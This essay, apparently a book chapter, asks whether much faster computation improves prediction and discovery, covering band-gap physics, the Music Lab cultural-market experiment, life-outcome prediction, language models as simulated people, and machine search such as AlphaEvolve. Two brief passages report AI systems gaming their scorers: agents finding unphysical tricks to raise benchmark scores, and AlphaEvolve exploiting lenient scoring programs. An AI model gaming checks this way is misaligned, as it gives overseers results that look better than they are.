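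More speed doesn't create new opportunities in a simulated world that has run out of them. If each Avida instruction takes 1,000 operations, a machine that performs 10^30 operations per second could run 10^17 populations through the full 2003 experiment every second. That would be enough to measure to many decimal places the chance that EQU evolves, but the simulation would still reward only the same nine functions.

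## Electrons in a crystal: known laws, unaffordable sums

Avida's designers invented its rules, but the electrons in ordinary matter follow laws of nature, which physicists have known for about a century. In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. A fast mind might therefore hope to calculate properties of matter that people now have to measure.

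A computational physicist who writes as titotal tested this hope on the band gap. Electrons in a crystal can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. In a semiconductor or an insulator, the band gap is the energy difference between the top of the highest filled band and the bottom of the lowest empty one. It is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV) in silicon and 5.5 eV in diamond. The gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asked how long a computer would take to find the band gap of any new material to within 1 percent, given only its elements and crystal structure. For silicon, that means an error of about 0.01 eV.

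### The many-electron problem

The law in question is the Schrödinger equation. Every electron repels every other, so nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. Its solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to each possible combination of positions of all the electrons. On a grid with K points in each of three dimensions, one electron has K^3 possible positions, and N electrons have

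K^(3N)

combinations. The smallest repeating unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With 10 points per dimension, their joint state needs 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so most of these numbers repeat one another, but about 10^62 different ones remain once each electron's two possible spin directions are included.

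Each extra electron multiplies the list by 1,000. A computer a million times better could therefore handle only two more electrons.

Density functional theory (DFT) avoids the list. It rests on a proof from 1964 that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density, the average number of electrons at each point. On the same grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that DFT is exact in principle. But nobody knows one part of the formula, the exchange-correlation functional, which gives the energy that comes from quantum effects among the electrons. A single exact functional would work for every molecule and material. Without it, physicists have to choose from hundreds of approximations.

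The local density approximation (LDA) treats each point as if it lay in a uniform gas of electrons with the same density. Another common functional, PBE, also accounts for how quickly the density changes from place to place. Hybrid functionals such as HSE06 calculate part of the energy more exactly, which takes longer.

DFT has a further difficulty with band gaps. The gap is the energy needed to remove an electron minus the energy released by adding one. A standard DFT calculation describes imaginary electrons that move independently, and physicists estimate the gap from their energies. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) points out that this estimate generally differs from the real gap even with the exact functional. A method called GW takes more computation but directly calculates the energy of adding or removing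 an electron, including how the other electrons rearrange in response.

### What accuracy costs

titotal compared the two methods on a 128-core computer. The time for LDA grows as N^3 and the time for GW as N^4. If 100 electrons take LDA one minute and GW 100 minutes, the times grow as follows:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
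| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Speed helps much more here than it does with the full wavefunction. A million-fold speed-up would let GW handle about 32 times as many electrons in the same time.

The exponent can also fall, as in *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used a version of GW that averages over random combinations of electron states instead of going through all of them. The work then grows only slightly faster than N. On about 1,000 graphics processors, it calculated energy levels in a silicon cluster with 35,144 electrons in minutes. By the N^4 rule, titotal's computer would need nearly three million years. The random error was below 0.03 eV per level, which doesn't include any difference between GW itself and experiment.

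*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of GW and two leading functionals against measured band gaps. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for simpler functionals on a smaller set of crystals. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

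| Method | Average error on 94 crystals (eV) | Average error on 15 crystals (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | – | 1.41 |
| PBE | – | 1.18 |
| HSE (hybrid functional) | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| mBJ (functional tuned to measured gaps) | 0.58 | – |
| GW, one pass, simplified | 0.46 | – |
| GW, one pass, full | 0.31 | – |
| GW, repeated until stable | 0.60 | – |
| GW, repeated, with extra corrections | 0.30 | – |

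LDA's gaps are typically about half the measured size. For a typical gap of 2 eV, titotal's target of 1 percent error is 0.02 eV, and even the best method's error is 15 times that. That method was also so computationally demanding that Großmann and colleagues could complete it for only 101 of 171 crystals, all with six atoms or fewer in the repeating unit.

More computation doesn't always improve the answer. Because LDA makes gaps too small, it overestimates how well electrons shield one another's charge, while standard GW underestimates this shielding. In a single pass of GW that starts from LDA, the two errors partly cancel. Repeating the calculation until the result stops changing removes LDA's error but not GW's, and the gaps come out about 15 percent too large.

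Even the best variant seems to rely on luck of this kind. For diamond it gives a gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV, but it ignores the vibration of the atoms, which lowers the real gap by about 0.4 eV. A second error of nearly the same size offsets this omission. Good agreement on familiar crystals therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement on a new one.

titotal concluded that no current technique could guarantee 1 percent for an arbitrary material, and these results support that. They don't show that no future technique could. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, succeeded without solving the Schrödinger equation for a protein. It could do so because biologists had already measured about 170,000 protein structures for it to learn from.

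### Learning from measurements and from costlier calculations

Far fewer measurements exist for band gaps. Carvalho and colleagues trained a neural network on 752 materials to predict the difference between the gap calculated by DFT and the measured gap. On materials the network had not seen, its corrections cut PBE's average error by 49 percent, to 0.47 eV, and HSE06's by 19 percent, to 0.45 eV. This made PBE, which takes less compute, almost as accurate as HSE06, but neither came close to an error of 1 percent.

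Inconsistent measurements limit this approach. For the 249 materials with more than one published gap, the highest and lowest values typically differed by 0.20 eV, about a tenth of a typical gap. With this much disagreement, it would be hard even to check whether a model was accurate to 1 percent.

Other researchers train functionals on calculations. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Skala, a neural-network functional. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, mostly in molecules, calculated with wavefunction methods that need much more computation. Chemists usually want an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole. On a standard set of chemistry problems, Skala's error was 2.8, compared with 3.2 for the best hybrid functional they tested, although the computation Skala needs grows only as N^3.

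Skala's training included no crystals, yet Pototschnig and colleagues found that its average band-gap error on their 15 crystals was 0.43 eV, about the same as the hybrid functional HSE's. Using a different published measurement for one crystal, boron arsenide, changes which of the two has the smaller error. Skala also predicted atoms too close together in all ten solids whose structure the researchers tested, perhaps because training on molecules was not enough for it to predict solids accurately.

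AI agents now search for functionals that people can write as formulas. In *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*, Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a catalogue of possible corrections to an existing functional. The catalogue allowed about 800,000 combinations, too many to test every one, so the model chose which to try. The search used known physical constraints and data such as the energies of single atoms, with no fitting to real molecules or solids. The best functional it found reduced the average band-gap error on 24 solids from 1.26 to 0.96 eV, but was less accurate about the spacing of atoms.

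*Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026) reports a functional that agents tuned to reference energies for a set of molecules. On reactions between molecules kept out of the search, its error was 11.7 percent lower than a leading hybrid's. An earlier search, described in *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (Duston, Liang and colleagues, 2026), achieved a reduction of about 9 percent. Duston, Liang and colleagues warn that a model able to find real improvements can also find unphysical tricks that only raise its benchmark score.

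Machine-learned force fields predict the forces on atoms from the atoms' positions, without modeling the electrons. They can simulate far more atoms for far longer, which helps with studying vibrations and defects, but they do not produce a band gap on their own. Most are trained on DFT calculations, and Luise and colleagues note that they inherit DFT's errors.

### Learning from the equation itself

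Neural-network wavefunctions need neither measurements nor costlier calculations. Quantum mechanics guarantees that no trial wavefunction ψ has an average energy below the true minimum, E₀:

⟨ψ|H|ψ⟩ / ⟨ψ|ψ⟩ ≥ E₀,

where H is the part of the Schrödinger equation that represents energy. The network takes in the positions of all the electrons and outputs the value of ψ. Training lowers the average energy, which the computer estimates from a random sample of positions instead of all 10^84 combinations. *Large Electron Model* (2026) argues that any general model of many electrons will have to learn from the physics in this way.

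In *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (2025), Jiang, Wen and colleagues reached errors of about 1 kilojoule per mole, or 0.01 eV, for a range of molecules. Larger networks gave smaller errors, but the improvement also required a new training method, according to *Position* (2026), an overview of machine learning in quantum chemistry.

Crystals are harder because the simulated piece must contain many electrons before it behaves like a solid. One earlier method needed more than 80,000 GPU hours for a single system. In *Transferable Neural Wavefunctions for Solids*, Gerard, Scherbela and colleagues (2024) trained a network on small pieces of lithium hydride and then transferred it to a piece with 108 electrons, using about a fiftieth of the earlier method's compute. In *QERNEL*, Nazaryan and Fu (2026) trained one network for up to 150 electrons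 in a model of layered semiconductors.

Gerard and colleagues calculated total energies, and a band gap is a small difference between large totals:

gap = E(N + 1) + E(N − 1) − 2E(N).

Here E(N) is the lowest energy with N electrons. For the 108-electron piece of lithium hydride, the total energy is about 6,000 eV and the gap is about 5 eV. A 1 percent error in the gap is less than one part in 100,000 of the total energy, although errors common to all three energies would cancel.

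A quantum computer could store the wavefunction much more compactly. Ten qubits have 1,024 joint states, enough for the 1,000 positions of one electron, so about 300 reliable qubits could hold the state of all 28 electrons and their spins. The computer would still have to find the right state, and theorists have shown that this is probably too hard for some systems of interacting electrons, even with a quantum computer. Real materials may be easier, since many settle into their lowest-energy state when they cool. titotal thought quantum computers might work for some problems in chemistry, but expected them to take many years to become useful.

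### The crystal in the laboratory

An exact solution for silicon would still describe only an ideal crystal. The band gap of a real block of silicon also depends on its temperature, pressure and impurities, and on whether its atoms form an orderly crystal at all. Silicon's gap shrinks by 4 percent, from 1.17 to 1.12 eV, between absolute zero and room temperature. Impurities can affect other properties far more. At room temperature, adding one phosphorus atom per million silicon atoms increases the number of free electrons about five-million-fold.

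Großmann and colleagues found several such problems when they investigated their largest errors. Their calculation for copper sulfide gave no gap, but the measured gap is 1.1 to 1.2 eV. The mismatch probably arises because the atoms in real samples are disordered and not in exact two-to-one proportions. The team calculated a gap of 1.29 eV for scandium nitride. Older measurements gave about 0.9 eV, but a recent one, probably on a cleaner sample, gave 1.1 eV.

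Sometimes the calculation exposed a bad measurement. One experiment on barium oxide gave 4.8 eV, while the calculation gave 4.07 eV. The sample's surface had reacted with carbon dioxide, and two older experiments agreed with the calculation. A superintelligence could check published data like this on a huge scale, but it could learn what was on a particular sample's surface only if a person or an instrument examined the sample.

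A few measurements are often enough to predict how a crystal will behave. In a cubic centimetre of silicon with one phosphorus atom per million, the phosphorus atoms could be arranged in about 10^(3 × 10^17) ways, but the crystal would conduct electricity equally well in nearly all of them. An engineer therefore needs to know only the phosphorus concentration. In a transistor small enough to contain only a few dozen impurity atoms, their positions also matter.

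titotal illustrates the general point with a password. Suppose an AI has a week of chat with somebody and a note saying that the password is the name of their first cat. The family adopted the cat from a stranger, who had already named it. The chat contains almost no information about the stranger's taste in names, so more computation would hardly improve the AI's guess.

### Screening candidates

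Rough calculations are still useful for choosing which materials to make. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidates with 100 electrons each. On titotal's computer, evaluating them all would take 1.9 years with GW and a week with LDA. If LDA eliminated 90 percent, evaluating the remaining 1,000 with GW would take 69 days, and the laboratory could then make the best 20.

The first filter has to be loose because it can discard good materials. LDA predicts that scandium nitride and silver fluoride are metals with no band gap, but their measured gaps are about 1.1 and 2.8 eV.

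The second filter only has to improve the odds of choosing a suitable material. Suppose the laboratory wants a band gap within 0.1 eV of 1.4 eV. The errors of the best GW variant have a standard deviation of 0.45 eV. If they follow a bell curve, roughly 18 percent of the materials with a calculated gap of 1.4 eV will qualify. In Carvalho and colleagues' data, 61 percent of measured gaps lie between 1 and 3 eV, which suggests that about 6 percent of semiconductors chosen at random would qualify. Twenty samples chosen with the filter would then include three or four suitable materials, compared with about one if they were chosen at random.

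Most of the 20 would still fail, and Luise and colleagues say a large fraction of candidates fail in practice. More accurate functionals would reduce that waste. A computer a million times faster would finish both rounds of calculation in about seven seconds but would not speed up the laboratory work.

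## Hit songs in parallel worlds: can cultural outcomes be predicted?

Unlike a crystal's band gap, a song's success depends partly on who has already heard it. The entertainment industry is bad at predicting hits. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, point out that eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, and cite an estimate that major record labels lose money on 90 percent of the artists they sign. Harry Potter may still have been bound to succeed because it was what readers wanted. Testing that would require releasing the book in several copies of the same world, much as Lenski evolved twelve populations of the same bacteria.

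### The Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that made such copies on a small scale. The researchers built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them free. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website assigned the rest at random to eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. The download counts in every world started at zero.

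The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. The first version showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second showed them in a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. The table gives inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them.

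| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (sorted list) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality without download counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality with download counts, in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Seeing the counts also made success less predictable, in that a song's share of the downloads differed more, on average, between two worlds when people saw the counts than when they didn't. The difference was about 50 percent larger in the second experiment than in the first, though that increase just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated*, one song came first in one world and 40th in another.

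Quality still mattered, though it left much of a song's success unexplained. The researchers measured a song's appeal by its popularity among people who saw no download counts. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Salganik and Watts calculated that knowing every song's appeal would reduce the error in predicting download shares in one world of the second experiment by only 16 percent, compared with guessing that all 48 songs would do equally well.

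In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international visitors, knowing the songs' appeal reduced the error by 38 percent. These visitors each listened to twice as many songs, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not be enough to remove the unpredictability. This is convincing for knowledge about the participants as a group. But different people visited each world, so someone who knew each visitor's tastes and order of arrival might have predicted a good deal more.

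A song's average rank was much more stable than its rank in any one world. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the first two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. A simulator with an accurate model of the visitors could therefore have predicted how well a song would typically do, even if it couldn't predict how the song would do in a particular world.

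### How an early lead lasts

The likely mechanism is cumulative advantage, in which success attracts more success. Suppose two equally good songs, A and B, start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The chance that A gets the next three downloads is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

A then leads by four to one. The next listener has an 80 percent chance of picking A, and A's expected share stays at 80 percent however long the market runs. A has a 15 in 16 chance of being ahead in the long run. If the first three listeners had picked B, the odds would be reversed.

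Before anyone has chosen, every final split between the two songs is about equally likely. After 1,000 new downloads, A's share of them has only a 6 percent chance of being between 47 and 53 percent. If the listeners ignored the counts and tossed coins, the chance would be about 95 percent.

A song can overcome a bad start if it is much better than its rival. Suppose B has four downloads and A has one, but each download of A attracts twice as many new listeners as a download of B. If both songs grow at their average rates, they draw level at 16 downloads each. If A is only 10 percent more attractive, they draw level at about four million each, and listeners in most markets would have moved on to other songs by then. This fits the Music Lab experiment, where only the best and worst songs had fairly reliable results.

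*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment in which the researchers reversed the popularity ranking for some of the 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs tended to recover their popularity.

The design of the market also affects how much early luck matters. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites a finding that an item's position in a list matters twice as much as social influence. This may explain much of the difference between the first two experiments. In the mathematical model of *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), a market becomes predictable when it lists songs by quality instead of popularity, because social influence then helps the best songs become the most popular.

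Even an unpredictable market becomes easier to forecast once it has started. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) used the Music Lab data to identify winners very early in a market's life, though this still requires waiting for the first listeners.

### Discoveries that several people made

Scientific discoveries seem to depend less on early luck. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable"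 once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem.

One reason for the difference is that physical facts are the same for everyone. Oxygen turns liquid under the same conditions in every laboratory, whatever other chemists believe, but there are no such fixed conditions under which a song becomes a hit.

The examples are weaker evidence than they look because of how Ogburn and Thomas chose them. Kelly (2010) reports that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. Their list therefore leaves out discoveries that only one person made, and it can't include discoveries that nobody made.

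Suppose 1,000 discoveries are possible, and discoverers are spread among them at random, with an average of one each. Under the Poisson distribution, about 368 discoveries would have no discoverer, 368 would have exactly one, and 264 would have two or more. A historian could list 264 discoveries made by more than one person, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries were never made. If the average were three discoverers each, only about 50 would never be made.

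A historian could tell the two cases apart by the share of discoveries made that had more than one discoverer, which is 42 percent in the first case and 84 percent in the second. Estimating that share requires a list of discoveries chosen without regard to how many people made them.

The count also depends on what the historian treats as the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas named five men credited with the steamboat, but five steamboats can differ, just as five proteins that do the same job can. The inventors also inherited much the same science. Their near-simultaneous success suggests that the next step was likely once the earlier ones had been taken, but it doesn't show that a civilisation starting from scratch would take the same route. A forecaster in the 1870s might well have expected someone to invent the telephone soon, without being able to predict that Bell would get the patent.

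### Predicting individual lives

Predicting what will happen to a particular person is hard even with years of data about them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and the outcomes for half the families to train their models on.

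The contest scored predictions by R², the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error about 11 percent smaller than guessing the average does. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

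To check whether the six outcomes were an unlucky selection, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, trying up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the child's height, with an R² of 0.62. The researchers had used only half the families so far, and they did not test the newest methods.

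Larger datasets have not solved the problem either. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some used government records on nearly six million people, and others used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people. The best survey model identified 66 percent of the people who had a child, and 91 percent of its positive predictions were right. The best model based on government records identified 64 percent, and 55 percent of its positive predictions were right.

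The survey had an advantage because it asked people whether they intended to have a child. A model that used only their answers to that question did better than most of the survey models in the contest. With the government records, using data on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the predictions.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. The best survey model reached an F1 score of 0.76, where F1 combines the two percentages above into a number between 0 and 1. Because of this chance, even a model that knew everyone's age, partnership and intentions perfectly would reach a maximum score of between 0.86 and 0.94. The contestants therefore had room to improve, though the true limit may be lower, because luck also affects jobs, health and relationships.

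Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining error better methods could remove. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), which draws on interviews with 40 of the American families, concludes that researchers should expect unpredictability even with complex algorithms and large datasets. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) replies that some of the error researchers call irreducible shrinks as data and methods improve. One team in the Dutch contest turned people's records into written life stories for a language model, which scored 0.57, slightly below the best model on the same records. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) reports that the team could easily have written longer stories with more computing power. More speed might help a little, but it can't reveal intentions that nobody recorded.

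Totals are much easier to predict than individual cases. If each of six million people independently had a 15 percent chance of having a child, the total would typically differ from the expected 900,000 by only about 0.1 percent. Real forecasts of births are less accurate because a recession or a new policy can affect everyone at once.

### Language models as simulated people

To simulate a culture, a superintelligence would need simulated people, and researchers now often use language models as stand-ins for people. The models are best at predicting average reactions. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues reported that GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites that paper and a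 July 2026 report that AI models have probably matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events. However, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against trusting a model's predictions about an experiment just because its simulated answers look realistic.

Models are much worse at imitating particular people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", language models given detailed information about real individuals. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's answers at only 0.20 on average, and were only slightly more accurate than the same model's answers without the personal information.

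An earlier study of more than 1,000 people had reported 85 percent accuracy for twins based on two-hour interviews. That figure is the share of answers the twins matched, divided by the share people repeat when asked again. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, the twins matched 68 percent. A model can also match many answers without capturing how individuals differ. If 70 percent of people give the same answer to a question, a model that gives this answer for everyone is right 70 percent of the time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that even richer personal descriptions don't make models faithful to individuals.

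Simulated groups have had mixed results. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) simulated 5,525 students in 221 classrooms and compared their ranking by attention with real survey data, finding correlations of 0.11 to 0.15. *Bias Cascade* (2026) repeated classic social experiments with small groups of language-model agents. In one experiment, an early upvote should have raised later ratings, but it raised them in only about one run in eight and lowered them just as often.

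*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with 16 worlds of agents for each model and found that the agents tended to herd. So language-model agents can follow the crowd in one set-up and ignore it in another. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) warns that such results can depend on how researchers build the simulation.

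A fast mind that wanted to know the range of possible cultures could run a million simulated music markets and measure how often each song won, but all the percentages would be wrong if its simulated listeners copied one another too much or too little. Real culture has had only one history, so the mind would have to check its simulated listeners against experiments like that of Salganik and colleagues, which compared eight worlds of real listeners who chose among a few dozen songs for a few minutes.

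## Machine search for ideas, programs and proofs

Generating many ideas by machine is of little use if most of them are the same. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model propose about 4,000 research ideas. Only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates.

The team recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language models and similar systems to write ideas and to review human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. A model can apparently produce ideas that experts find novel even if it repeats itself most of the time.

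### What a longer run would add

A single count can't show how many more ideas the model would have produced with more computing. If it was choosing among 200 equally likely ideas, each would have turned up about 20 times in 4,000 attempts, and further attempts would produce almost no new ones. But some ideas are probably much more common than others, as some RNA shapes are. Suppose an idea's frequency is proportional to 1/r², where r is its rank from most to least common. The number of different ideas then grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so a million times as many attempts would yield about 200,000 ideas instead of 200.

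*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that responses from different models also resemble one another. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, two different models' responses to the same open-ended prompt had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. In the paper's best-known example, nearly all the models asked to write a metaphor about time compared it to a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results. They grouped the metaphors using several methods and found that the metaphors did not fall into two clusters. The original study had also used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. With a stricter baseline, only part of the effect remained. Changing the prompt reliably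 made the responses more varied, although the original study had concluded that such measures were inadequate. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists. Their result on prompts suggests that, with the same amount of computing, a search using many different prompts would cover more possibilities than a search using one.

A longer list of ideas is useful only if somebody can pick out the good ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77 percent of the time.

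Small differences in a judge's accuracy matter a lot when the list of ideas is long. A knockout contest between 256 ideas takes eight rounds. If the best idea has a 0.6 probability of winning each comparison, its chance of winning the contest is 0.6^8, or 1.7 percent. With a probability of 0.77, its chance is 12 percent. A random draw would pick it 0.4 percent of the time. Repeating each comparison would help if the judge's errors were random, but not if the judge consistently preferred the wrong kind of idea.

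Even experts can misjudge an idea before anyone has tried it. In a 2025 follow-up, Si's team had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the model and from experts. After seeing the results, reviewers lowered their scores for the model's ideas much more than for the experts'.

### Repeated sampling

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts include at least one success with probability

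1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with rare RNA shapes, a million-fold speed-up makes it possible to find solutions that are a million times rarer. A language model usually picks each word at random from its predictions, which gives almost any text some chance, so p is seldom exactly zero, but it can easily be too small for a search to succeed in practice. If a proof has s steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, the whole proof succeeds with probability q^s. With 100 steps and q = 1/2, success takes about 1.3 × 10^30 attempts on average.

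If a checker can test each step as soon as the model writes it, the model can retry only the failed step. The average number of attempts then falls from 1/q^s to s/q, which is 200 in this example. The reduction is smaller for real proofs, because a step can pass the checker without leading towards the theorem.

The searcher also has to recognise a success. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

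p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If one attempt in a million is right and the checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, only one accepted answer in 10,000 is right. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the share that are right stays the same. For most of them to be right, the checker has to accept fewer than about one in a million wrong answers. Occasional mistakes do little harm only when right answers are common.

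### Can training reach new solutions?

Reinforcement learning can raise p. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that this only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They compared trained models with the "base" models they came from, before reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models also sometimes produced the same lines of reasoning as the trained models.

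An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises the chance to 90 percent for 70 of them but cuts it to zero for the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about five problems and the trained model about 63. With 200 attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all 100, while the trained model still solves only 70.

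Yue and colleagues found that six popular training methods behaved similarly. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, did introduce new reasoning patterns.

Other researchers soon disputed the general conclusion. In May 2025 a team at NVIDIA reported that much longer training let a model solve some problems that its base model had failed at every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training, which moves a model from easier problems to harder ones. The claim is plausible because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until the model succeeds at least once. If p is one in a billion, a model may never succeed during training, but practice on easier problems could raise p until it does. Rewards for simpler functions had the same effect in Avida. AlphaZero's network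 started by playing at random, so training can take a program far beyond its starting ability, at least in games.

The dispute is still open, partly because a limited number of attempts can't show that p is zero. A base model that fails 1,000 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3 percent. I think the distinction matters less in practice than it seems. Training that raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in ten makes the solution practical to find, even if the base model could have found it eventually.

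### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses a language model to improve programs. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results. AlphaEvolve shows the language model some of the best programs so far and asks it for changes. It runs and scores each new program, so a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to run. The best programs become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs that differ from the best ones, so that the search doesn't narrow too early to one approach.

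Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it for several. The system suits problems where the goal is to find an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. One example is the kissing problem, which is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere when all are the same size and none overlap. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had already found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

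AlphaEvolve often did better by changing the program that searches for an object than by changing the object itself. A language model takes seconds or minutes to produce one suggestion, but a good search program can test millions of arrangements by ordinary calculation. AlphaEvolve sometimes found different search programs for different stages, such as a broad search at the start and fine adjustments at the end.

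Many of AlphaEvolve's failures came from the scoring. It was very good at finding loopholes, such as a score that was too lenient about approximate solutions. If a scoring program tests an inequality at only 1,000 points, a function that satisfies it only at those points gets full marks. The researchers had to make the scoring stricter, and in some cases exact.

AlphaEvolve also made little use of the structure of the prime numbers on some number theory problems, even with hints from experts. It found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, which is only weak evidence that none exists. A high score also can't prove that nothing better is possible. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how human experts review the system's output, check the numbers and reconstruct missing arguments.

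### The Riemann hypothesis

AlphaEvolve needs a score that can rise by degrees, but an attempted proof is either valid or not. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous statement without a proof. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

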